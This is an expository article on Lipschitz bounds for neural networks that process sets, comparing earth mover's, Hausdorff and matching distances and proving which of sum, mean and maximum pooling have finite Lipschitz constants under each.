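# Lipschitz bounds for neural networks that process sets

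## Set-processing networks, Lipschitz constants and distances between sets

A Lipschitz bound for a neural network is a number that limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Researchers study these bounds largely because trained networks are fragile. A change to a photograph too small for a person to see can change the label an image classifier gives it, and a small enough Lipschitz bound rules this out for changes below a certain size. Most of the research is on networks whose input is a vector of fixed length, such as the pixel values of an image. Other networks take a set as input, meaning a collection of vectors with no order and often no fixed size. How far such an input moves depends on how one measures the distance between two sets, and reasonable ways of measuring it give different results.

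### Inputs without an order

The standard example is the point cloud. A lidar sensor on a car, or a 3D scanner, returns a list of points in space, each with three coordinates and perhaps a colour. The file stores the points in some order, but that order carries no information. A scan of 1,000 points has 1,000! possible orderings, all of which depict the same object. A document takes the same form if each word is replaced by a vector that encodes its meaning and the word order is dropped. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Skianis, 2025) treats short film reviews this way. Because a word may occur twice in a review, the collection is strictly a multiset, an unordered collection that can hold the same element more than once, though researchers often say "set" for both.

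Particle physics supplies a third kind of data. A high-energy quark or gluon in a collider turns into a jet, a spray of particles whose number varies from one collision to the next. Physicists can sort the particles, for instance by momentum perpendicular to the beam, but other orderings are possible. *Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2024), a review of jet classification, treats the unordered set as the more natural description.

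Sorting the points would let an ordinary network read each one from a fixed slot, but sorting is unstable. Suppose points are sorted by their horizontal coordinate, and two of them have almost the same horizontal coordinate but very different heights. A tiny shift can swap their places in the list, which abruptly changes the contents of two slots. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, argue that no ordering avoids this problem in general, because a stable ordering would have to map a high-dimensional space onto a line while keeping nearby points near each other. In their experiments, a plain network did poorly on sorted points, and only slightly better than on unsorted ones.

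Another option is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) compared two such networks with their own order-free design on the simple task of adding up digits. They trained every model on at most 10 digits and tested it on up to 100. The order-free design kept its accuracy on the longer collections much better than the recurrent networks did.

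### Element network, pooling, output network

That order-free design has three parts:

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\operatorname{pool}\{\phi(x) : x \in X\}\Big).$$

The element network $\phi$ maps each element separately, with the same weights, to a vector of $K$ numbers. The pooling step merges these vectors into a single vector of $K$ numbers, where $K$ is called the pooled width. The output network $\rho$ turns the pooled vector into the final answer, typically one score per class. If the pooling step gives the same result in every order, then $f$ is permutation invariant, meaning that its output does not depend on the order of the elements.

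Two designs published in 2017 established the pattern. Deep Sets, by Zaheer and colleagues, pools by adding the vectors. PointNet, first released as a preprint in 2016, takes the maximum in each coordinate. The survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) writes both in one notation, in which only the pooling step differs. Another survey, *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), credits Deep Sets with the design principles that later set networks follow. Common alternatives are averaging and attention, which is a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the elements.

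Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2018), in *Energy Flow Networks*, list several familiar quantities from jet physics that have this form. For the number of particles in a jet, $\phi$ returns 1 for every particle and $\rho$ returns the sum unchanged. For the jet's mass, $\phi$ returns each particle's energy and momentum, and $\rho$ computes the mass from their sums. A neural network of this form learns $\phi$ and $\rho$ from examples.

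In principle, the restriction to this form excludes few functions. Zaheer and colleagues proved that when the elements come from a countable collection, every permutation-invariant function is some $\rho$ applied to a sum of some $\phi$. For elements with real-valued coordinates, they proved this only for sets of one fixed size. For networks that pool with a maximum instead of a sum, Qi and colleagues proved that their design, with a large enough pooled width, approximates any function of fixed-size point sets that is continuous in the Hausdorff distance, defined below. Both results concern what the networks can represent, and neither limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

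The three-part formula describes the core of PointNet, so a bound for the formula does not automatically cover the full published model. That model also contains two small alignment networks. Each uses the whole cloud to predict a matrix and multiplies every point (or every point's vector) by it, so how one point is processed depends on all the others.

### The Lipschitz constant

Take a function $f$ from one space to another, with a distance $d_{\text{in}}$ on inputs and a distance $d_{\text{out}}$ on outputs. The function is Lipschitz if some finite number $L$ satisfies

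$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le L \, d_{\text{in}}(x, x') \quad \text{for every pair } x, x'.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. On the number line, $f(x) = 3x$ has constant 3, but $f(x) = x^2$ has none because its slope grows without limit. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known constants (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a mathematician at Bonn who wrote down a version of the condition in 1864 while studying Fourier series.

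Neural networks are chains of simple functions, and the constants of a chain multiply. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then applying the definition twice gives

$$d\big(g(f(x)), g(f(x'))\big) \le L_g\, d\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le L_g L_f\, d(x, x').$$

If an element network has constant 2, the pooling step 1 and the output network 3, the whole network has constant at most $2 \times 1 \times 3 = 6$, so an input change of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.6. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector has, in Euclidean distance, a constant equal to the largest singular value of $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.

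Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper limit on the network's constant, but this limit can be loose. Suppose the first layer doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is too large because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as Nikolentzos and Skianis note, so in practice people use upper limits. Here, "Lipschitz constant" means the smallest valid $L$, and "Lipschitz bound" means any proved upper limit on it.

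### What "certified" means

Researchers use Lipschitz bounds mainly to certify that a classifier is robust. They can also test robustness with an attack, an algorithm that searches near a given input for a small change that flips the predicted class. If the search finds one, the classifier is fragile at that input. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a failed search is inconclusive, because the network may be robust or the search may have missed such a change. A search can try only some of the infinitely many possible changes, whereas a certificate proves that no change within a stated distance alters the prediction. A Lipschitz bound provides this proof by limiting how much the class scores can move within that distance. If the leading score is far enough ahead, no other score can overtake it.

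Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. Heavy training on distorted examples may produce a network that is robust but whose robustness can't be proved. For a linear classifier, one can calculate the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of label, but that distance may be tiny. They also point out that a certificate concerns stability, not correctness. If the classifier labels a bathtub as a sofa, a certificate at that input guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same wrong label.

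A network without a certificate may still be stable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a positive answer guarantees stability but a negative one leaves the question open. A loose Lipschitz bound has the same limitation. If a network's true constant is 1 but its bound is 4, its certificates will be a quarter as large as the true constant would justify.

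Every certificate also depends on the distance used to compare inputs. For images, the usual choices are norms on the pixel vector, and Zhao treats the choice as an assumption about what an attacker can do. The choice matters more for sets, because two inputs can be at distance zero under one distance but not under another.

### Three distances between sets

Let $X = \{v_1, \dots, v_m\}$ and $Y = \{u_1, \dots, u_n\}$ be two multisets of vectors, and write $\|v - u\|$ for the Euclidean distance between two vectors. Nikolentzos and Skianis study three distances between $X$ and $Y$, each built from the distances between their elements. All three can be computed in time polynomial in the number of elements.

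The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats each multiset as a pile of earth with total mass one, spread equally over its elements. It is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is mass times distance:

$$d_{\text{EMD}}(X,Y) = \min_{F} \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_{ij}\,\|v_i - u_j\|, \qquad F_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j F_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{m}, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

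Here $F_{ij}$ is the mass moved from $v_i$ to $u_j$. The two sums require every element of $X$ to send all its mass and every element of $Y$ to receive its full share. The resulting distance is also called the Wasserstein-1 distance.

The Hausdorff distance looks only at the worst-placed element. For each element of either set, find the nearest element of the other set. The largest of these gaps is the distance:

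$$d_H(X,Y) = \max\Big( \max_i \min_j \|v_i - u_j\|,\; \max_j \min_i \|v_i - u_j\| \Big).$$

Both halves are necessary. Every element of $\{0\}$ has an exact counterpart in $\{0, 100\}$, and only the reverse comparison reveals the stray 100.

The matching distance pairs elements one to one at the least total cost. If one multiset is larger, some of its elements remain unpaired, and each of those costs its own length. For $m \ge n$,

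$$d_M(X,Y) = \min_{\pi} \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|v_{\pi(i)} - u_i\| + \sum_{i=n+1}^{m} \|v_{\pi(i)}\| \Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orderings of the elements of $X$. For $m < n$ the two multisets swap roles.

The EMD between $\{0, 1, 5\}$ and $\{0, 1, 8\}$ is 1. Each element carries a third of the mass, and moving the third at 5 to 8 takes $\tfrac13 \times 3 = 1$ unit of work. No plan takes less, because the work is always at least the distance between the two averages, which are 2 and 3. The Hausdorff distance is 3, because 0 and 1 are in both sets, and 5 and 8 are each the other's nearest element in the opposite set. The matching distance is also 3, because the best pairing matches 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and 5 with 8.

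The multisets $\{1\}$ and $\{1, 1\}$ both have all their mass at 1, so the EMD between them is 0. The Hausdorff distance is also 0, because every element of one multiset has an equal element in the other. The matching distance is 1, because it pairs one 1 with another and adds the norm of the unmatched 1.

| First multiset | Second multiset | EMD | Hausdorff | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 5} | {0, 1, 8} | 1 | 3 | 3 |
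| {1} | {1, 1} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {0, 0.1, 10} | {0, 10, 10.1} | 3.33 | 0.1 | 10 |
| {10} | {10, 0.1} | 4.95 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The last two rows show how much the distances can differ for the same pair of sets. In the third row, every element has a near neighbour in the other set, so the Hausdorff distance is tiny, but a third of the mass has to move from one end to the other. In the fourth, the extra element lies near zero and adds almost nothing to the matching distance, but it is a long way from the other set's only element.

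### Duplicates and pseudometrics

A metric is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), and equals zero only when the two objects are identical. A pseudometric need not meet the last condition. EMD and the Hausdorff distance are metrics on sets without repetition, but only pseudometrics on multisets, because both assign distance zero to $\{1\}$ and $\{1,1\}$.

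EMD and the Hausdorff distance lose different amounts of information. EMD depends on proportions, so it is 0 between a document and two copies of that document, but it is positive when one word becomes relatively more frequent. For example, the EMD between $\{0, 5\}$ and $\{0, 5, 5\}$ is $\tfrac56$, since a sixth of the mass has to move by 5. The Hausdorff distance between them is 0 because it depends only on which elements occur.

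Whether this is a defect depends on the data. A scanned object is the same even if the scanner records one of its points twice. In jet physics, many measurements require a related insensitivity, because a particle can split into two that fly in the same direction, and the measured value should not change when it does. Komiske and colleagues build this in by letting the element network read only a particle's direction and weighting its output by the particle's energy before adding, so the two fragments together contribute exactly what the original did.

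If two inputs are at distance zero, a Lipschitz function $f$ must give them the same output. The multisets $\{1\}$ and $\{1,1\}$ are at distance zero under both EMD and Hausdorff distance, but their sums are 1 and 2, so the sum has no finite Lipschitz constant under either distance. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove that the sum has a finite constant under the matching distance, as do the mean under EMD and the maximum under Hausdorff distance.

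The matching distance also fails to distinguish multisets that differ only in zero vectors. An unpaired zero vector has length zero, so $\{1\}$ and $\{1, 0\}$ are at distance 0. Nikolentzos and Skianis show that the distance is a metric if the zero vector is excluded and a pseudometric otherwise. They check the triangle inequality case by case, but padding the smaller multiset with zero vectors until the sizes agree gives a shorter proof. Each leftover $v$ is then paired with a zero and contributes $\|v - 0\| = \|v\|$, as in the definition. Adding further zeros to both multisets doesn't change the distance, because pairing $v$ with one zero and $u$ with another contributes $\|v\| + \|u\|$, which is never less than $\|v - u\|$. Any three multisets can therefore be padded to a common size, and following a pairing from $X$ to $Z$ and then one from $Z$ to $Y$ gives a pairing from $X$ to $Y$ whose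 total is at most the sum of their totals.

The matching distance depends on the origin, so it can change when both sets are shifted by the same amount. For example, shifting $\{1\}$ and $\{1,1\}$ by ten, to $\{11\}$ and $\{11, 11\}$, raises the matching distance between them from 1 to 11. EMD and Hausdorff distance do not change when both sets shift together.

### How the distances relate

When both multisets have the same size $M$, the matching distance is exactly $M$ times the EMD, as in the first row of the table, where $3 = 3 \times 1$. Any one-to-one pairing is also a plan for moving earth, with mass $1/M$ moving along each pair, so the EMD is at most the matching distance divided by $M$. The reverse inequality needs a proof because EMD also allows an element's mass to be split among several destinations, which might give a smaller total distance weighted by mass.

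It never is. With $m = n = M$, the constraints on $F$ say that every row and every column sums to $1/M$, so in the matrix $MF$ every row and column sums to 1. The matrices with non-negative entries and this property form a convex polytope. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem its corners are the permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The total work is a linear function of $F$, and a linear function on a polytope attains its minimum at a corner. Some optimal plan therefore sends all the mass of each element to a single partner, which is a one-to-one pairing, and

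$$M\, d_{\text{EMD}}(X,Y) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \|v_{\pi(i)} - u_i\| = d_M(X,Y).$$

Point clouds often fall under this case, since benchmarks commonly sample the same number of points from every object. The two distances then differ only in scale and rank all pairs identically. If one point in a cloud of 1,000 moves by 3 units, and no other pairing gives a smaller total distance, the matching distance is 3 and the EMD is 0.003. When the sizes differ, a small value of either distance no longer implies a small value of the other, as the second and fourth rows of the table show.

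The Hausdorff distance relates to EMD in one direction only. Suppose neither multiset has more than $M$ elements, and let $v$ be an element whose nearest counterpart lies at the full Hausdorff distance. It carries mass at least $1/M$, and all of that mass must travel at least $d_H(X,Y)$. Hence

$$d_H(X,Y) \le M\, d_{\text{EMD}}(X,Y).$$

When each set has three or more elements, no constant multiple of the Hausdorff distance bounds the EMD. This fact also appears in *Local Poisson Deconvolution for Discrete Signals* (2025), a statistics paper that compares the two distances for equally weighted points. In the third row of the table, moving the 10s further out increases the EMD without limit while the Hausdorff distance stays at 0.1. This cannot happen with two elements in each set, because some one-to-one pairing keeps every pair within the Hausdorff distance.

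These inequalities imply that a function with Lipschitz bound $L$ under Hausdorff distance has bound $LM$ under EMD, provided no set has more than $M$ elements. For clouds of up to 1,000 points, the bound grows by a factor of 1,000. Without a cap on set size, this conversion gives no finite bound.

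## Proofs for the pooling step: sum, mean and maximum

The element network and the output network each take a single vector, so bounds for ordinary networks apply to both. Pooling takes a whole set, so its proof uses the distance between sets. Below, $X$ and $Y$ are multisets of the vectors that the element network passes to the pooling step. Each vector has $K$ coordinates, where $K$ is the pooled width.

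### What invariance contributes

We assume for now that every set has exactly $M$ elements, and we write each set as an array with one element per row. The Frobenius norm of an array is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the Frobenius distance between two arrays is the Euclidean distance between them when each is read as one long vector. This distance depends on the order of the rows. For example, the arrays $(0, 100)$ and $(100, 0)$ hold the same set, but their Frobenius distance is about 141.

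Let $f$ be permutation invariant and $L$-Lipschitz in the Frobenius distance. If $P$ reorders the rows of $X$, the output stays the same, so

$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| = \|f(PX) - f(Y)\| \le L\,\|PX - Y\|_F.$$

The left side does not depend on $P$, so we may pick the ordering that makes the right side smallest:

$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le L \min_P \|PX - Y\|_F.$$

An invariant function that is $L$-Lipschitz on ordered arrays is therefore $L$-Lipschitz in the distance minimised over orderings. For the two arrays above, that distance is 0. The constant does not improve, because the minimised distance is never larger than the original one, so any $L$ that works for the minimised distance also works for the original. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) proves that the constants for the two distances are equal for a much wider class of symmetries, including reordering and rotation.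 *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) applies the same fact to the Frobenius norm, which is invariant and has constant 1.

Each kind of pooling needs its own calculation of $L$, because invariance does not determine $L$ or even guarantee that a finite $L$ exists. For example, the sum of the squared lengths of the elements is invariant but has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope, like that of $x^2$, grows without bound.

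For the sum, pair row $i$ of one array with row $i$ of the other:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^M v_i - \sum_{i=1}^M u_i\Big\| \le \sum_{i=1}^M \|v_i - u_i\| \le \sqrt{M}\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^M \|v_i - u_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The first step uses the triangle inequality and the second uses Cauchy–Schwarz. Both are equalities when every element moves by the same vector, so the constant is exactly $\sqrt M$. The mean is the sum divided by $M$, so its constant is $1/\sqrt M$.

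The maximum has Lipschitz constant 1. Fix a coordinate and suppose $X$ has the larger maximum there, at element $v_i$. In that coordinate, the partner $u_i$ is at most the maximum of $Y$, so the two maxima differ by at most the difference between $v_i$ and $u_i$. If $Y$ has the larger maximum, the same argument applies with the roles swapped. Each coordinate of the output therefore changes by at most the difference between some pair of rows in that coordinate, and summing the squares over all coordinates gives at most the squared Frobenius distance. No smaller constant works, because increasing a coordinate of a single element that already attains the maximum there changes the output by the same amount.

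With 1,000 elements, these constants are about 31.6 for the sum, 0.0316 for the mean and 1 for the maximum. If every element moves by 0.01 in the same direction, the Frobenius distance is about 0.316. The sum moves by 10 and the mean by 0.01, which are the largest changes their constants allow. The maximum also moves by 0.01, but its constant allows about 0.316.

The reordering argument also works without squaring. If we add up the lengths $\|v_i - u_i\|$ instead of their squares, the minimised distance is the matching distance, and the constants become 1 for the sum, $1/M$ for the mean and 1 for the maximum. For sets of equal size, EMD is the matching distance divided by $M$, so each constant is $M$ times larger under EMD. The proofs for sets of equal size use only standard vector inequalities. Sets of different sizes have no one-to-one pairing, and the choice of distance matters much more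 for them.

### Nine combinations of pooling and distance

Nikolentzos and Skianis determined whether each kind of pooling has a finite Lipschitz constant under each of the three distances, for sets of up to $M$ elements and for sets of exactly $M$. Attention pooling, which they also study, can lack a finite constant under all three. In the table, "none" means that no finite constant exists.

| Pooling | Set sizes | EMD | Hausdorff | Matching |
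|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | up to $M$ | 1 | none | none |
| Mean | exactly $M$ | 1 | none | $1/M$ |
| Sum | up to $M$ | none | none | 1 |
| Sum | exactly $M$ | $M$ | none | 1 |
| Maximum | up to $M$ | none in the paper; $M$ by the proof below | $\sqrt K$ | none |
| Maximum | exactly $M$ | $M$ | $\sqrt K$ | 1 |

When all sets have the same size, the maximum has a finite Lipschitz constant under all three distances, but the sum and the mean still have none under Hausdorff distance.

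### Proofs for mean, sum and maximum

**Mean under EMD.** Let $F$ be the optimal transport plan between $X$, with $m$ elements, and $Y$, with $n$. Each $v_i$ sends out mass $1/m$ in total and each $u_j$ receives $1/n$. The weights in the two averages can therefore be replaced by sums over the plan:

$$\frac1m\sum_i v_i - \frac1n\sum_j u_j = \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,v_i - \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,u_j = \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(v_i - u_j).$$

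By the triangle inequality, the length of the right side is at most $\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\|v_i - u_j\|$, which is the EMD. In physical terms, a pile's centre of mass cannot move further than its earth travels on average. The sets $\{0\}$ and $\{1\}$ have EMD 1 and means 1 apart, so the Lipschitz constant of the mean is exactly 1.

**Sum under the matching distance.** Suppose $m \ge n$ and let $\pi$ be the best pairing. Then

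$$\sum_i v_i - \sum_j u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v_{\pi(i)} - u_i\big) + \sum_{i=n+1}^{m} v_{\pi(i)}.$$

The triangle inequality, applied term by term, bounds the length of the right side by the matching distance. In the definition, an unpaired element contributes its own length to the distance because adding that element to a set changes the sum by exactly that length. The sets $\{0\}$ and $\{1\}$ again show that the constant cannot be smaller than 1.

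**Maximum under the Hausdorff distance.** Write $h$ for the Hausdorff distance. Fix a coordinate and let $v$ be an element of $X$ that attains the maximum there. Some element $u$ of $Y$ lies within $h$ of $v$, so in this coordinate $u$ is at most $h$ below $v$, and the maximum of $Y$ is at least as high as $u$. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ gives the reverse comparison. Each of the $K$ coordinates therefore moves by at most $h$, and

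$$\|\max X - \max Y\| \le \sqrt{K h^2} = \sqrt K\, h.$$

The sets $\{(1,0),(0,1)\}$ and $\{(0,0)\}$ attain this limit for $K = 2$. Both elements of the first set are at distance 1 from the origin, so the Hausdorff distance is 1. The maxima are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, which are $\sqrt2$ apart. For larger $K$, the set of $K$ unit vectors along the axes and the set containing only the origin attain the limit in the same way.

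That example needs $K$ elements, and smaller sets have a smaller constant. Each coordinate can be assigned to one element that attains the larger of the two maxima. For every coordinate assigned to an element $v$, the proof compares $v$ with the same element $u$, its nearest in the other set. The squared changes in these coordinates therefore sum to at most $\|v-u\|^2 \le h^2$. There are at most $m+n$ such elements $v$, so the bound improves to $\sqrt{\min(K,\,m+n)}\;h$. With a pooled width of 1,024 the general bound is 32, but for sets of at most five elements it falls to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The constant $\sqrt K$ is exact when sets may have $K$ or more elements, but is only an upper limit when they are much smaller. Even for large sets it describes a worst case, and the maximum stayed well below it in the measurements of Nikolentzos and Skianis.

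### Why each distance suits one kind of pooling

The successful pairs are not a coincidence. A feature, here, is a function that assigns one number to each vector. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, a standard result on optimal transport, describes EMD through the averages of features:

$$d_{\text{EMD}}(X,Y) = \sup_{g}\,\Big|\operatorname{mean}_{v\in X} g(v) - \operatorname{mean}_{u\in Y} g(u)\Big|,$$

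where $g$ runs over all features with Lipschitz constant at most 1, and "sup" is the least upper bound of the values on its right. In other words, EMD is the largest disagreement that mean pooling can show when no feature changes faster than distance. Bueno (2021), in *Universal Approximation for Neural Nets on Sets*, a doctoral thesis, proved the counterpart for the maximum:

$$d_H(X,Y) = \sup_{g}\,\Big|\max_{v\in X} g(v) - \max_{u\in Y} g(u)\Big|.$$

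The argument above for a single coordinate shows that the right side cannot exceed $d_H$. To show that it reaches $d_H$, let $q$ be the element farthest from the other set, say in $X$, and let $g(v) = -\|v-q\|$. The maximum of $g$ over $X$ is 0, at $q$. The maximum over $Y$ is $-d_H$, because the nearest element of $Y$ is at distance $d_H$ from $q$.

The matching distance has a formula of the same kind, provided $g$ is zero at the zero vector. Padding the smaller set with zero vectors changes neither the matching distance nor the sum of $g$. The padded sets have equal size, so multiplying the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula by that size gives

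$$d_M(X,Y) = \sup_{g,\; g(0)=0}\,\Big|\sum_{v\in X} g(v) - \sum_{u\in Y} g(u)\Big|.$$

Each distance is therefore the smallest for which the corresponding pooling operation has Lipschitz constant 1 for every such feature. A smaller distance between sets would give stronger guarantees but would exclude some of these features.

These formulas also explain why $\sqrt K$ appears for the maximum and not for the mean. To measure how far a mean vector moves, we can project everything onto the direction of movement. The projection is a single feature with Lipschitz constant 1, and the mean of the projections equals the projection of the mean. The maximum does not commute with projection. Its coordinates may come from $K$ different elements, each moving in its own direction, so the proof has to bound them separately.

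### Counterexamples for the failing pairs

As before, no finite Lipschitz constant exists if two sets at distance zero have different outputs, or if output distance divided by input distance grows without limit over some family of sets. The examples below use real numbers, and placing those numbers along one coordinate axis extends the examples to any pooled width.

| Pooling and distance | First set | Second set | Distance | Pooled values |
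|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, Hausdorff | {0, 100} | {0, 100, 100} | 0 | 50 and 66.7 |
| Mean, matching | {100} | {100, 0.1} | 0.1 | 100 and 50.05 |
| Sum, EMD | {1} | {1, 1} | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Sum, Hausdorff | {1} | {1, 1} | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Maximum, matching | {−100} | {−100, 0.1} | 0.1 | −100 and 0.1 |
| Mean, Hausdorff, equal sizes | {0, 0.1, 100} | {0, 100, 100.1} | 0.1 | 33.4 and 66.7 |
| Sum, Hausdorff, equal sizes | {0, 0.1, 100} | {0, 100, 100.1} | 0.1 | 100.1 and 200.1 |

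Where the distance is 0.1, shrinking 0.1 towards zero (and 100.1 towards 100) makes the ratio arbitrarily large. Limiting the size of the elements therefore does not bound the ratio, and neither does limiting their number, since no set in the table has more than three elements.

For sets of equal size, the mean and sum can fail to be Lipschitz with respect to the Hausdorff distance only if each set has at least three elements. If each set has two, their elements can always be paired so that no pair is farther apart than the Hausdorff distance between the sets. The mean therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 and the sum has constant 2. Nikolentzos and Skianis state their negative results for every set size of two or more, but their counterexamples use three elements.

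The maximum fails under the matching distance only when coordinates can be negative. The new element, 0.1, adds little to the distance because it is close to zero, but it raises the maximum a lot because it is far above −100. If no coordinate is negative, as when the element network ends in a ReLU, padding the smaller set with zero vectors leaves its maximum unchanged, and the result for equal sizes applies to the padded sets. The maximum therefore has constant 1 under the matching distance for such inputs, whatever the set sizes. The mean still fails for these inputs, because its counterexample, $\{100\}$ against $\{100, 0.1\}$, has no negative numbers.

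### The maximum under EMD

Nikolentzos and Skianis state that the maximum has no finite Lipschitz constant under EMD on sets of at most $M$ elements. Their counterexample does not prove this, because it uses sets of more than $M$ elements whenever the proposed constant $L$ is at least $M$. They build two sets of $m$ elements each, where $m$ is the smallest whole number above $L$. The sets differ in one element, which is the largest in every coordinate and moves by 1. This shifts $1/m$ of the mass, so the EMD is $1/m$, while the maximum moves by 1. The ratio is $m$, which exceeds $L$.

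Ruling out $L = 4$ this way takes five elements, and ruling out $L = 1{,}000$ takes 1,001. If sets can have at most $M$ elements, the construction cannot rule out $L = M$. The paper uses a similar construction with growing sets to show that the sum is not Lipschitz under EMD, but that result still holds when set size is limited, because $\{1\}$ and $\{1,1\}$ are a counterexample with at most two elements.

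For the maximum, a finite constant does exist once $M$ is fixed. Take a coordinate in which the maximum of $X$ is higher than that of $Y$ by $D$, and let $v$ be an element of $X$ that attains it. This element carries mass at least $1/M$. Every element of $Y$ is at least $D$ lower in that coordinate, so all of this mass has to travel at least $D$, wherever it goes. Hence $d_{\text{EMD}} \ge D/M$, or

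$$D \le M\, d_{\text{EMD}}(X,Y).$$

If $Y$ has the higher maximum, we instead follow the mass that arrives at its highest element. Each coordinate of the output therefore changes by at most $M$ times the EMD.

Applying this to all $K$ coordinates separately would give a bound of $\sqrt K\,M$ for the whole vector. The same number comes from combining the Hausdorff bound $\sqrt K$ with the inequality $d_H \le M\,d_{\text{EMD}}$ from the previous section. A more careful count removes the $\sqrt K$. Let $D_k \ge 0$ be the gap between the maxima in coordinate $k$, and choose one element that attains the larger maximum. For each pair $(v_i, u_j)$, let $w_{ij}$ be the vector with entry $D_k$ wherever the chosen element is $v_i$ or $u_j$, and 0 elsewhere. The two elements differ by at least $D_k$ in each of those coordinates, so $\|v_i - u_j\| \ge \|w_{ij}\|$. With $F$ the optimal plan,

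$$d_{\text{EMD}}(X,Y) = \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\|v_i-u_j\| \ge \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\|w_{ij}\| \ge \Big\|\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}w_{ij}\Big\| \ge \frac1M\,\|\max X - \max Y\|.$$

The last step holds because coordinate $k$ of $\sum F_{ij}w_{ij}$ equals $D_k$ times the whole mass of the chosen element, and that mass is at least $1/M$. The maximum is therefore $M$-Lipschitz under EMD on all sets of up to $M$ elements, including pairs of different sizes. The paper's construction with $m = M$ shows that no smaller constant works.

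The paper's counterexample proves that, without a limit on set size, the maximum has no finite Lipschitz constant under EMD, so any constant must depend on $M$.

The usefulness of a constant of $M$ depends on how the set changes. If one point in a cloud of 1,000 moves by 0.1, the EMD is at most 0.0001 and the bound on the change in the maximum is at most 0.1, which the output can reach. If all 1,000 points move by 0.1 in the same direction, the EMD is 0.1 and the bound is 100, although the maximum moves by only 0.1. The Hausdorff bound is much tighter in that case, at most 3.2 for a pooled width of 1,024.

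### Padding, duplication and set size

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the role of set size clearer. It studies when a network trained on small inputs behaves consistently on large ones. It starts from a rule for when a small set and a larger one count as the same object, such as zero-padding, which equates $\{3, 5\}$ with $\{3, 5, 0\}$, or duplication, which equates it with $\{3, 3, 5, 5\}$. It then defines the distance between two sets by bringing both to a common size and minimising over orderings, as in the argument from invariance.

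To compare sets of different sizes, the matching distance pads the smaller set with zeros and adds up the distances between matched elements, while EMD duplicates elements until the sizes agree and averages those distances. Adding zeros leaves the sum unchanged, but duplicating every element doubles it, so the sum has no finite Lipschitz constant under EMD. The mean is unchanged by duplication, but adding a zero moves it towards the origin. Duplication doesn't change the maximum either, and adding a zero changes it only when some coordinate is negative in every element.

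The maximum still lacks a size-independent constant under EMD, so ignoring duplicates is not enough. Levin and colleagues consider a family of averages that give long movements more weight:

$$\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\|v_i-u_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

The minimum of this quantity over orderings is the Wasserstein-$p$ distance. For $p=1$ it is EMD, and as $p$ grows it approaches the length of the longest single movement, called the Wasserstein-$\infty$ distance. If the highest of $M$ elements moves up by 1 and the others stay in place, the distance is $M^{-1/p}$ and the maximum changes by 1, so the ratio of the change in the maximum to the distance is $M^{1/p}$. With 1,000 elements, this ratio is 1,000 for $p=1$ and about 32 for $p=2$. It grows with the size of the set unless $p=\infty$, the case in which Levin and colleagues prove that the maximum transfers across sizes.

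The Wasserstein-$\infty$ distance is never smaller than EMD or the Hausdorff distance, so the mean keeps its constant of 1 and the maximum its bound of $\sqrt K$. Both bounds therefore hold in the same distance at every set size. However, this distance can be large when proportions change only slightly, which makes the bounds weaker for such changes. Between $\{0,5\}$ and $\{0,5,5\}$, for example, it is 5 because some mass has to move from 0 to 5, while EMD is only $\tfrac56$.

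Levin and colleagues also ran untrained networks with random weights on growing samples from a normal distribution. With mean pooling, the outputs converged, and the error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples. With sum or maximum pooling, the outputs diverged. The sum has more terms as $n$ grows, and the largest of $n$ normal samples keeps rising because the distribution has no upper limit.

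### Which functions each pooling can approximate

The same distances determine what the networks can learn to represent. In *On the Representation Power of Set Pooling Networks* (2021), Bueno and Hylton characterise the functions that networks with maximum or mean pooling can approximate uniformly, meaning with an error below any chosen tolerance on all sets at once. Their theorem covers sets of any finite size whose elements lie in a closed and bounded region. It extends Qi and colleagues' result for maximum pooling, which covered sets of one fixed size.

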